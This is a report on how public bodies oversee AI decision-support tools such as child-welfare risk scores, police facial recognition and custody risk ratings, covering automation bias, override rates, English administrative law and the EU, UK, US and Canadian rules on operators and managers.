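# Operator discretion and management oversight when public bodies use AI decision support

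## How public officials use AI decision support

A decision-support system is software that gives an official a score, a flag, a match, a recommendation or a draft, and leaves the decision to that official. Police forces use such systems to pick wanted people out of a crowd, job centres to predict who may stay out of work, and child-protection services to choose which reports to investigate. Many of these systems use machine learning, which finds statistical patterns in past records and applies them to new cases. Others follow rules that people wrote.

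An operator is the official who receives the system's output and acts on it, such as a detective, caseworker or benefits officer. A manager is anyone who supervises operators or decides whether and how a public body uses the system, from a team leader to a chief constable.

### Four kinds of output

A risk score estimates how likely some event is. Since August 2016, child-welfare hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have seen a score from 1 to 20 for reports of possible neglect or abuse. According to the county's public description of the system, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, staff weigh the score alongside their own experience when deciding whether to open an investigation, offer services or do something less intrusive.

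An alert or match notifies the operator that a person or transaction resembles something on a list. Live facial recognition is the clearest example. A camera films passers-by, and software turns each face into a string of numbers and compares it with a watchlist. If the likeness is above a set threshold, the software alerts nearby officers, who decide what to do. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales were using it in March 2026. In London in 2024–25, 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts were correct, and they led to 962 arrests. Officers still had to decide how to respond to a correct match, and more often than not they did not make an arrest.

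Some software also recommends an action. Goldsmith and Yang (2025), in *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance*, describe a Danish system that predicts which jobseekers risk long-term unemployment and suggests programmes for them. Caseworkers may accept or reject the suggestions.

The newest kind of decision support is generated text. Meers, Leishman and Salter (2026), in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, report that dozens of English local authorities are piloting software that records a social care assessment, transcribes it and summarises it into a standard form. CARE, a charity, puts the number of authorities using such tools at 85 in its briefing *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), citing the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The briefing also mentions official records that wrongly warned of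 suicidal thoughts. Whoever next opens the file will base decisions on the summary, even though it contains no score or advice.

One tool can combine several kinds of decision support. *AI and Government Workers* (Shorey, 2025) describes a tool that Nevada was developing in July 2025 for a backlog of 40,000 unemployment appeals. The tool would transcribe the hearing, summarise the evidence and write an analysis of whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. An official would then approve or override the analysis.

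### How common the systems are

The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) found that 27 of the 36 member countries surveyed used AI in public services in 2025, compared with 22 of 33 two years earlier. Thirty-one used it in internal processes, and fifteen used generative AI to write reports or summaries that inform decisions. The United States and Germany did not take part.

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 AI uses across 41 agencies in the US federal inventory for 2025, 69% more than the year before. Some of that growth reflects changes in reporting. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* notes that NASA went from 18 entries to 425 largely because it changed what it reported, and that the inventory mixes live systems with pilots, plans and retired projects. The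 inventory also leaves out the Department of Defense. Brookings found that nearly 60% of the projects whose stage agencies reported had not got past the pilot. Agencies classed 445 uses as "high-impact", a category closer to the decision support systems this report covers.

*AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, Makridis's report for the polling firm Gallup, found that 43% of US public employees used AI at least a few times a year in late 2025, up from 17% in mid-2023. In New Zealand, reported uses of AI doubled from 272 to 545 between two successive counts, although fewer organisations replied to the second, according to the government's digital service site, Digital.govt.nz. In England, the Local Government Association's *State of the sector* (2025) found that 83% of responding councils were using or exploring generative AI and 20% were using predictive systems. Only a third of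 councils replied, and those keen on AI may well have been more likely to do so.

None of these counts separates decision support from chatbots and minute-taking, but they suggest that a council official today is more likely to encounter an AI-written draft than a risk score. However, the research on how officials handle AI outputs is mostly about scores and alerts, which have been around longer.

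### One referral, from the call to the signature

Suppose a school nurse calls a county hotline about a six-year-old boy. He has come to school hungry several times, and his mother has twice arrived late and drowsy to pick him up. The family and the county are fictional, but the procedure is roughly the one Allegheny County followed in its first years with the tool, which *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes.

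The caseworker who takes the call checks the details with the nurse, looks the family up in official records and adds the other people in the home, here the mother and a fourteen-year-old sister. This already requires judgement about who belongs to the household and what exactly the nurse is alleging. Errors can also arise, since a name can match the wrong person, a record can be years out of date, and a family that has just moved from another state may have hardly any records.

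The system then calculates a score for each child and shows the caseworker the highest. In this case it is 18 out of 20.

In Allegheny County, a child's risk score reflects the estimated probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024) explains that the developers built the first version of the model from nearly 77,000 past referrals and some 800 items of administrative data, such as earlier reports about the family. The county's public description refers to the likelihood of "harm", but the model uses removal as a proxy because courts record removals and nobody records harm as such. Some children suffer harm that no court hears about. The first version also predicted whether anyone would report the child again, but the developers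 dropped that target because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse. Developers and managers also exercise judgement when they make these choices, long before a call comes in. During the first year, a glitch showed Allegheny's staff some wrong scores.

The caseworker now reads the file and finds that the 18 is the sister's score. Three earlier reports concern the sister, all from when the mother's former partner lived in the house, and he left four years ago. The caseworker calls the nurse again and learns that the mother started a new medicine last month and that the grandmother has moved in to help, neither of which is in any database.

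Officials can add the most at this step, but it is also the easiest to rush. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports a load of more than 80 screening decisions a day. *Sibyl* (2021) reports that in a Colorado county, observed before screeners had a score to look at, a team decided each referral after one or two minutes of discussion. In the county that *Better Together?* (2025) describes, one team member typically looks up the records while another types the main points into a shared document, so the discussion may miss a detail that neither picks out.

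The caseworker decides to close the report without an investigation, which child-protection staff call screening out, and to offer the family help. The recorded reason is that the old reports concern a man who has left and that the grandmother is now at home. This may be the kind of knowledge a model lacks, but it may equally be wishful thinking, since nobody has checked that the grandmother is there in the mornings.

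The county requires a supervisor to approve any decision to screen out a case that scores 18 or more. The supervisor has the score and the note, with other cases waiting, and can ask who confirmed that the grandmother was present or simply sign. If the supervisor signs and the hotline receives no further reports about the family, the county may never learn whether the decision was right. The county learns within weeks that an investigation was needless, because an investigator visits and finds little, but it can go years without noticing a child whose case it wrongly screened out.

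Allegheny's screen now shows "high-risk protocol" instead of a number for the highest scores if there is a child under 16 in the home, and sets the decision to "investigate" by default. For scores of 12 or below, the default is not to investigate if every child is at least seven. Supervisors can change either default, and the department says they regularly do.

### What can go wrong between the operator and the output

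Discretion is an official's freedom, within law and policy, to choose between courses of action in a particular case. Goldsmith and Yang quote a 1969 definition that includes the choice to do nothing, which is often the choice that matters in child protection. An override is a decision that departs from the system's output, as when the caseworker above used discretion to override an output of 18.

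Automation bias means following an output despite signs that it is wrong, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. The caseworker would have shown the first form by reading the file, seeing that the reports concerned a man long gone, and sending an investigator anyway because the score was 18. The second form is harder to spot. If the family had just arrived from another state, the score might have been 4, and a caseworker reassured by it might not have called the nurse back.

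Selective adherence means following an output more readily when it agrees with what the official already believes. A caseworker who already distrusts a family takes a high risk score as proof but would have explained away a low one. Selective adherence and automation bias call for different remedies, because an official with automation bias trusts the system too much in general, while one who adheres selectively may override it often and still get little from it except confirmation.

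### Support, automation and the right to say no

An automated system's output takes effect by itself, while a decision support system's output has no effect until an official acts on it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU institutions' privacy regulator, argues that a decision can still be automated when a person makes it. If the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automatic, which the paper calls "quasi-automation", a borrowed term. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision and frequently followed the tool. This doesn't by itself show that they deferred to it, because a good officer and a good tool would also agree most of the time. Distinguishing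 deference from agreement requires knowing what officers did when the tool was wrong.

Officials who write rules run into the same difficulty. The US government reserves its stricter safeguards for AI that serves as the "principal basis" for a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that this "can be really hard to tell", and that it would be much easier to test whether AI is part of the decision process at all. Brookings found 32 uses that agencies had moved out of the higher-risk class between 2024 and 2025. Agencies justified more than half of these changes by saying that the AI was not the principal basis.

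Operators with a formal right to override a recommendation may not use it, partly because they fear blame or want to avoid extra work. The EDPS notes that operators may hold back in case the recommendation later proves correct, and that they may feel unqualified to challenge a system that handles specialised data. In interviews that Allegheny County Department of Human Services summarises, some screeners felt under pressure to follow the score or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreement required. Screeners also did not know what data went into the score or how the model weighed them, and some reran it with slightly altered details to find out. Where the output is a summary, as in Nevada's plan, a reviewer who did not attend the hearing has little to check it against except the recording, which takes time to play.

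Still, staff sometimes use their right to override the tool. The same paper reports that in the tool's early period, Allegheny's supervisors overrode it in about a quarter of the cases it marked for mandatory investigation. The department runs the tool and thinks well of it, but has no obvious motive to exaggerate how often its staff disagree with it. The override rate does not show whether the overrides were good decisions.

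### Three views of who should decide

One view is that a trained official must keep the decision, because no set of records holds everything that matters about a case. A second is that officials should rarely override a system that has proved more accurate than they are, because most of their overrides will make the result worse. A third is that the institution must be accountable for the tool, because an operator working on one file cannot see or fix a fault that affects thousands. Ben Green, whom Shorey cites, similarly argues that policies that rely on human oversight shift responsibility onto workers and away from the bodies that build and deploy the systems.

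Much of the disagreement is about facts. People disagree about whether operators notice when an output is wrong, and whether the cases they override are the ones in which the system erred. They also disagree about whether training or a duty to give reasons can improve either, and whether managers find the faults that operators miss and act on them. Evidence can settle a good part of this, but not the question of who owes the family an explanation when a caseworker and a supervisor have both signed and the score was wrong.

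## The view that a trained official must keep the decision

Much of the case for leaving decisions with officials goes back to Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). Lipsky wrote about police officers, welfare workers, teachers and lower-court judges, who deal with the public directly and have wide discretion over benefits and penalties. No legislature can write instructions for every case, so somebody has to decide whether an applicant is employable, or whether parents are unwilling to pay for their child's studies. Lipsky concluded that the decisions and routines of front-line workers "effectively become the public policies they carry out". On that account, a government that changes how caseworkers decide changes its policy, even if it doesn't amend any rules.

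The best-known British definition of discretion comes from Lord Scarman, the judge who reported to Parliament on the Brixton riots of 1981. Writing about the police, he called it "the art of suiting action to circumstance". Fraser Sampson, a former UK commissioner for biometrics and surveillance cameras, quotes this definition in *Should police AI have discretion?* and adds that the most intrusive police powers are all discretionary.

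Lipsky did not think that front-line officials generally use their discretion well. A summary by the book's publisher, the Russell Sage Foundation, describes overburdened workers who fall back on routines and simplifications, which can divert a policy from its purpose. The argument is only that somebody must interpret the rules, which leaves open who should.

### Where discretion goes when software arrives

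*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) follows Dutch student grants through several decades of computerisation. At first, officials judged each application individually. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and sometimes called students to ask how they were getting on. Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, initially to store records and print letters. But automating one step meant standardising the one before it. By the early 1980s, the computer proposed each decision and the official could accept or reject it. Officials were still formally responsible, but in practice they "merely pressed a button". After a new law in 1986, the computer decided alone, and a person looked at an application only if the student objected.

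The decision support of the early 1980s lasted only a few years, and officials had lost most of their discretion before they lost the job.

Speeding fines changed in the same way. Until 1990 a Dutch police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. Under the system that followed, a camera photographed the number plate, a computer issued a fixed fine, and a missing sign no longer reduced it.

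Bovens and Zouridis argue that the discretion moved to system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts, who decide how to interpret vague terms and which records to link. The designers of the student finance system, for example, wrote into the software a reading of the travel expense rules that an administrative court later rejected. A designer's misreading affects everyone whose case the software handles, rather than only the people on one caseworker's caseload. Machine learning gives designers further choices, such as which outcome to predict. Allegheny's developers chose to predict removal from home.

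Both Dutch cases come from large agencies applying detailed if-then rules, and Bovens and Zouridis left open whether policing, teaching or nursing would change in the same way. They did not regret every part of the change, because they thought the new agencies left hardly any room for arbitrary power. But they worried that nobody had worked out how to hold the designers to account.

### What English law asks of an officer with a risk score

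Supporters of this view can also appeal to law that long predates the software. *Algorithm-assisted decision-making in the public sector* (Oswald, 2018) applies three principles of English administrative law, which governs how public bodies use their powers, to officials who work with algorithms.

Suppose a custody officer, who is responsible for people held at a police station, must decide whether to bail a man facing an assault charge, and a tool rates the man as high risk. Durham's Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) gave custody officers ratings of this kind. They used it to help choose offenders for Checkpoint, a programme that dealt with some people outside court while they tackled problems such as addiction.

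A public body may not fetter its discretion. It may adopt a general policy, but it must remain willing to listen to someone whose case is different. In a 1962 case the court held that an authority may not pursue consistency "at the expense of the merits of individual cases". Officials also may not hand the decision to someone else, and a Home Secretary once broke this rule by acting as a "rubber stamp" for other people's advice. Oswald argues that staff who rely unthinkingly on an algorithm could be breaking the same rules. If a police force built the tool, it may have fettered its discretion, and if an outside company runs it, the force may have delegated the decision unlawfully.

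So the custody officer cannot treat a "high" score as a reason in itself to detain the man. After charge, the officer must release him unless there is good reason to think that only detention will stop him from, for instance, offending again, hurting someone or interfering with justice. The score does not answer that question. A high score means that the man resembles people who went on to offend, but he might still be safe to release to his brother's house in another town. There may also be good reason to detain a man with a low score, if he spent the evening threatening a witness.

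Harriet Green's *Consciousness over Code* (2024), a paper on police decisions, starts from the same principle. Officers must exercise their statutory discretion themselves, so a custody officer must do more than sign the decision. Green warns that building an algorithm into the decision may interfere with this discretion, even where it makes the force more efficient. Her remedy is judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully. But review usually happens after the event and only if somebody brings a case, and a person held needlessly for one night may never do so.

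The custody officer must also consider relevant factors and ignore irrelevant ones. In *Venables*, the Home Secretary wrongly considered newspaper campaigns and public demands when setting the minimum term for two boys who had committed murder. Statisticians use "relevant" differently. Oswald cites the criminologist Richard Berk, who argued that a model can include shoe size if it helps to predict reoffending, whatever the reason. A lawyer would ask whether an officer could lawfully have considered shoe size without the tool. Oswald expects courts to tolerate most predictors that have an explainable link to the purpose, so the relevance requirement probably won't keep many factors out of a model.

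An officer's discretion matters more when the model leaves out relevant information. HART used only Durham Constabulary's own records, not those of neighbouring forces or the Police National Computer. The officer may also know about the suspect's job, family or mental health, the victim's situation, or intelligence linking the suspect to organised crime. Oswald says that officers must be free to consider this information, and that their forces must expect them to do so and to record how.

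Oswald concedes that when a person and a statistical model have the same data, the model predicts better. The case for letting an officer decide therefore depends on the officer knowing something the model doesn't or answering a different question. An officer who has only the model's score and a brief look at the person being assessed may have little to add.

Oswald also warns against judging the decision by the prediction alone. If an officer bails a woman the tool rated medium risk, and she reoffends, the decision may still have been right, because she had strong family ties and a plan to deal with her drug problem. This is fair, but it makes the officer's judgement harder to test, since an officer could offer a similar defence after almost any bad outcome.

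The third principle is the duty to give reasons. English courts have never imposed this duty generally, but where it applies, the reasons must be intelligible and adequate, and must leave no substantial doubt about whether the decision-maker made a legal error. In *Doody*, a case about prison terms, the court held that the Home Secretary must show "how his mind is working". Oswald argues that an official who uses an algorithm will have to do the same. A 2017 Supreme Court ruling supports this argument, because it held that the content of the duty should not in principle depend on the procedure.

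Citing only the tool's "high" score would hardly meet that standard. Publishing the whole model would not help much, because HART has more than 4.2 million decision points, most of which depend on earlier ones. The officer needs to know which factors most affected this score and whether the developers trained the model on people like this man. The record should then show whether the officer agreed with the score and, if the officer followed it, why.

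How much explanation an official needs depends on the time available and the stakes. Oswald gives the example of an officer at a domestic violence call, who must decide quickly whether to make an arrest and may not benefit from details about the tool's uncertainty. Managers should have those details instead. A parole decision allows more time and can seriously affect both victim and offender, so the official needs a much fuller explanation. Bail decisions fall between the two.

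None of these principles bans the tool. Oswald even suggests that courts may one day expect public bodies to seek an algorithmic risk assessment as relevant information. But a public body should not use an algorithm where it would prevent officials from exercising discretion, whether because the model cannot include some relevant factors or because part of the decision cannot be coded. Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment Policing Models*, went further and argued that some decisions affect people's welfare so greatly that algorithms should not influence them at all.

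### Four conditions for effective oversight

An officer can have the legal right to decide and still be unable to use it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if that person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

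Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The custody officer has it if bailing the man leads to his release. If an inspector reverses every decision that departs from the score, the officer has only what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option". Losing a real choice also seems to change how people see their own part in events. In a drone-crash experiment, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. This does not show that they oversaw the drone any worse.

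Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to act well. The officer needs to understand what the score predicts, where it tends to fail, what the alternatives to detention are and what each would probably lead to. An officer who sees a "high" score first may mainly notice the facts that fit it, so Sterz and colleagues suggest letting people form their own view before they see the output.

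An officer near the end of a night shift, with a queue of people waiting, may notice that a score looks wrong but not pursue the doubt. That is a failure of self-control, which Sterz and colleagues define as the ability to choose any available course of action and carry it out. Boredom can have the same effect as exhaustion. When a system has been right for months, it is rational to pay it less attention, but the habit remains when the system goes wrong.

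Finally, the officer must want to do the job properly, which means trying to reduce risk while giving due weight to the interests of everyone affected. A racist officer who raises the risk rating of Black suspects could satisfy the other three conditions and still make the outcome worse. Incentives can also distort intentions. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report after each override may let a bad output stand because they doubt they could justify rejecting it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) builds on the four conditions and argues that designers cannot rule out bad intentions, but can make good ones more likely by designing work that people find motivating and satisfying.

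Sterz and colleagues equate the first three conditions with moral responsibility. If they are right, a force cannot make an officer morally responsible by obtaining a signature when it has not explained the score to the officer or has left the officer no real choice.

The definition is less useful for deciding whether a particular arrangement is good enough. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave "sufficient" knowledge and "fitting" intentions vague, because the standard should vary with the setting, and they do not say how effective oversight must be in a given setting. A police force could easily claim to meet all four conditions on paper.

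### Why responsibility needs a person

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that public administration depends on moral agents, people who can be held responsible for what they do. In a democracy, a chain of responsibility runs from the front line up to elected politicians. It works because officials, unlike software, care about promotion, disgrace and punishment. Schmitz and Bryson call an arrangement in which responsibility is lost between people and machines an "ethics sink". They blame ethics sinks on bad design and think public bodies can avoid them if lines of human accountability are clear and staff can check that the system is working.

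They also draw on Bernardo Zacka, a political theorist who values the variety of moral outlooks among officials. Colleagues who differ correct one another, and some of them will question an instruction or blow the whistle. If every office adopts the same system, much of that variety could disappear. Lipsky's point about unforeseen cases weakens as software learns to handle more information, but Zacka's argument does not, because even a system that understood every file perfectly would apply the same outlook to all of them.

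Bureaucracies also restrain their officials' consciences on purpose, which is in tension with this view. Max Weber, the German sociologist, thought the ideal civil servant carried out an order as though personally convinced of it. The argument about responsibility requires someone in the chain to be answerable, but not necessarily the custody officer, since a chief constable can also lose their job.

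### The objection that discretion lets in prejudice

The Dutch grants office also shows how discretion can go wrong. Its officials gave a girl a smaller grant than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department once saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for a degree. Scarman's definition of discretion came from a discussion of street searches, which fell disproportionately on Black people. Lord Sales, then a justice of the UK Supreme Court, argues in *Information Law and Automated Governance* (2023) that automation can eliminate capriciousness by applying rules consistently, and can leave a record that lets reviewers see how officials used their power.

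Defenders of discretion can reply that the law already treats prejudice as an abuse of discretion. An official who reduces a grant because the applicant can sew has considered something irrelevant, and supervisors, appeals and courts exist to correct this. Oswald quotes two scholars who point out that judges and their clerks "can be questioned and rebuked for discriminatory behaviour". But courts can also fail to correct prejudice. In 1926 the Court of Appeal in England upheld a decision to dismiss all married women teachers. It is also easier to test a model for bias across thousands of cases than to test one officer's mind.

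Another reply is that removing the official does not remove the prejudice, because designers can build it into their definitions or train a model on the records of prejudiced officials. That is true, but it does not show that officials are less prejudiced than software. Sampson suggests letting officials decide and using AI to flag signs of bias across the organisation before the bias becomes part of its culture, an approach that supporters of discretion could accept.

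Lipsky's own answer was that working conditions do much to form officials' attitudes to the public, including their prejudices, and that people blame upbringing too much. Zacka (2018) describes how this can happen. Officials must repeatedly choose between going out of their way for one desperate person and offering only what they could offer everyone. Some burn out, and many others cope by narrowing their idea of what the job requires, often without noticing. If this is right, a public body that wants fairer decisions should give officials smaller caseloads and more time rather than rely on a training course.

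This view is expensive to put into practice because officials need enough time to consider each case. A custody officer with only a few minutes for each person will rely on a shortcut, and a risk score is at least a shortcut that can be tested. Whether officials with more time would do better than the score is an empirical question that the legal and moral arguments don't settle.

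## What current rules require of operators and managers

The main rules on decision support in Europe and North America call for a person who understands the system and is free to depart from its output. They also give public bodies duties such as monitoring the system's performance and keeping logs. The rules range from statute to advice, and the most detailed, in the European Union's AI Act, will not apply until December 2027.

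### The EU AI Act before and after December 2027

The EU's 2024 AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. A police force or benefits office is normally a deployer. The strictest duties concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many of these, including systems that assess eligibility for public benefits and several kinds used by police, courts and immigration authorities.

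Article 14 applies mainly to providers, who must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly and reject that output in any particular case. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Where a system identifies people at a distance, as live facial recognition does, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but EU or national law can lift this requirement for police and border authorities if it would be disproportionate.

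*Article 26*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, gives the full text of the Act's rules for deployers. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. The deployer must also monitor the system, and suspend it if there is reason to think that even correct use endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. It must tell people when a high-risk system helps to make a decision about them. If the Act requires a high-risk system to be registered, a public authority may not use it unless it is in the EU's database.

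Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. Longer retention matters when errors take time to appear. Allegheny's score, for example, predicts outcomes over two years, so a body that kept such a tool's logs for only six months would delete them before it could check the predictions.

The EU had planned to apply Articles 14 and 26 from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect a week earlier and postponed them. The regulation attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national supervisory arrangements. AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator, gives the new date for Annex III systems as 2 December 2027, and the National Law Review notes that the delay covers law enforcement. The wording of the two articles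 did not change. The 2024 text also gave public authorities until August 2030 to deal with systems already on the market before the high-risk rules applied.

Article 4, on AI literacy, applies now and covers AI systems of every risk level, but the same amendment weakened it. From February 2025, deployers had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since 27 July 2026, they have only had to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", and under the new text they need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. The legislators argued that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and was a heavy burden on smaller enterprises. The amendment also relaxes the duty for large public bodies, such as a national benefits agency.

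According to *AI literacy*, advice from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, organisations can choose any training from self-study to multi-stage courses, and need no certificate. The regulator recommends keeping good records of training, because a lack of AI literacy may count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if harm results. That gives managers a reason to record who attended, but attendance is weak evidence that someone can judge an AI system's output.

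Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. Whether a police force may lawfully use a tool can therefore depend on what its officers knew before they consulted it.

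### When a signature counts as a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Consent, a contract or a specific law can justify an exception, but the person can then usually ask for a human to review the case, and can contest the result. A separate directive sets a similar rule for police work on crime.

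If an official makes the decision, Article 22 does not apply, and the person affected loses the rights it provides. A public body could avoid the article by having an official click "approve", unless the law requires the official's involvement to be meaningful. European data protection authorities ruled out the crudest form of this in guidelines they adopted in 2018, under which a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

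In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that the agency's score was itself an automated decision where a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to lend. By the same reasoning, a risk score that a benefits office nearly always follows could count as the decision, even if an official signs the letter. The court did not set a percentage of cases in which a score must be followed for this to apply. The European Commission has since proposed changes to the GDPR, which are still under negotiation according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case.

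Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has now loosened its rules on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on these decisions took effect in February 2026, an organisation can make most significant decisions automatically as long as it tells people about the decision, lets them comment on it and contest it, and provides human intervention if they ask. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Police forces have a parallel set of rules.

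Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act does not define "meaningful". Anyone applying the test must consider how far profiling produced the decision, and a minister may specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, is more specific in its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection*, first published before the Act. Reviewers must take an active part, weigh the recommendation against all the available data and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. If they routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may legally count as solely automated.

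This test is more practical than most because it concerns what reviewers do over many cases. Reviewers may routinely agree with the system without deferring to it, so the regulator needs evidence of their assessments, which in most offices would mean case notes.

### Federal agencies in the United States and Canada

The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued Memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. The memorandum binds US federal agencies but not states, counties or local police, so it does not cover Allegheny County. Its stricter practices apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects. Agencies have cited this threshold when moving systems out of the high-impact category.

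Agencies must test a high-impact AI system before using it, write an impact assessment, monitor the system for harm and give affected people a way to appeal. They must also provide suitable human oversight. Operators need enough training and assessment to interpret the output and manage the risks. The training should be specific to the system, and the agency decides how often to repeat it. Agencies had a year to comply with these requirements.

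The memorandum mentions assessment, which is unusual because most rules require training without requiring a check that it worked, but it sets no pass mark. An agency that cannot meet the practices must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a written waiver. One permitted ground for a waiver is that compliance would unacceptably impede critical operations.

Canada's 2019 *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to federal departments. It covers software that assists an official as well as software that replaces one, so adding a person to approve the output does not exempt a department. The department first completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns the system one of four levels based on its likely effects. The system may decide alone at the lower two levels, but a person must make the final decision at the upper two.

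Training duties also rise with the level. At level two, staff need documentation on how the system works. At level three, they must complete training courses. At level four, the training must recur and the department must have a way to verify that staff completed it. Departments also report in the questionnaire whether staff can override the system and whether overrides are logged, and a "yes" counts towards a score for reducing risk. Canada therefore gives managers a clearer scale than the EU does, although even level four does not require the department to verify that staff are competent.

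### Police forces in England and Wales

The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, publishes authorised professional practice, which officers should follow unless they can justify departing from it. The College's *Data ethics principles* (2025) call it "essential that a human makes the final decision" where information from a data-driven tool may affect individuals or communities.

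The College says in *Ongoing monitoring* (2025) that officers should understand force policy and the tool's limitations. They should also know which data its outputs come from and "the associations and correlations it makes", so that they can explain their decisions. With a model as complex as HART, the force would have to summarise these for them. The guidance leaves officers to use professional judgement on whether to follow the AI, and they remain bound by the law and the police code of ethics either way.

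Managers have more duties than operators. Under *Embed* (2025), which is authorised practice, a force should test a tool first on historical data and then in real operations. The tests should show, as far as possible, that the tool is accurate and either works better than existing methods or does something new. If it fails, the project leader must decide whether to redesign it or recommend dropping it. Once the tool is in use, one senior person should have the power to halt it. Senior officers should make sure staff complete deployment logs, and the force should publish a register of deployments that affect the public.

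*Ongoing monitoring* adds that forces should give staff a way to raise concerns and set thresholds that trigger human review and retesting, but it gives no figures for the thresholds. The set of guidance it belongs to does "not introduce new obligations", according to the College of Policing's *Building AI-enabled tools and systems* (2025). Outside scrutiny is advisory too. The chief constable makes the final decision on whether to deploy a tool, as the College explains in *Governance*.

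The new national centre, PoliceAI, does not change chief officers' responsibility for judging whether using a tool is ethical and for taking operational decisions on what it produces. The College hosts the centre, which launched on 10 June 2026 (National Police Chiefs' Council, *New AI centre to free up frontline time, speed up justice*, 2026). According to the Home Office factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), the centre will test tools, publish guidance and help forces pay for set-up and training, but it will not make those ethical judgements or operational decisions.

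The clearest instruction to forces so far concerns generated text. *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported, two days before the launch, that forces had paused using AI in court statements over concerns about accuracy. Alex Murray, PoliceAI's interim director, had intervened. By August, a Derbyshire detective was under criminal investigation over allegations that a chatbot had produced paperwork meant to influence charging decisions, according to *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (Police Professional, 2026).

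That month the College of Policing released a national course, developed with PoliceAI, on Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant available to all forces. The course takes about ten minutes and has the slogan "Use. Check. Own." Users must check outputs before relying on them and remain accountable for whatever Copilot generates. The College's *National training for responsible use of generative AI* (2026) also prohibits using Copilot to create, edit or review evidential material without specific approval.

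Ten minutes may be enough to learn that rule, but it is not much preparation for checking a summary of a long interview, where the important error may be an omission. Forces may give their own further training.

The next systems will need more of that kind of checking. Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evaluation*, list summaries that support charging decisions among the possible police uses of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In its launch statement, *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, the government promises pilots in up to ten forces during 2026–27, in which AI will help officers sort, disclose and summarise digital evidence. All forces are to receive the tools in 2027. Ministers announced this national rollout before the pilots had produced results, whereas the College's practice is that a tool should meet clear success criteria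 before it spreads more widely.

PoliceAI will also run a public registry of the AI tools that police forces use, listing each tool's risks and the steps taken to reduce them. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, objects in *England and Wales growing gap between power and regulation of police AI* that forces may be able to leave out tools on grounds such as commercial interest or national security, and that completing the registry will not be compulsory. According to the factsheet, the government "expects" every chief constable to complete it and will act if any do not, but the factsheet does not specify how.

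On 25 November 2026 the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into police technology, with written evidence due by 3 February 2027. The committee's *New inquiry* (2026) asks how forces are adopting AI, what stops them from using technology better, whether national procurement will help, and what governance would keep police technology proportionate and maintain public confidence. None of the questions mentions training officers or their freedom to reject an output, although witnesses could raise both under governance.

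### The duties side by side

| Rule | Who needs training, and in what | Who may override | What the body must record | What managers must monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
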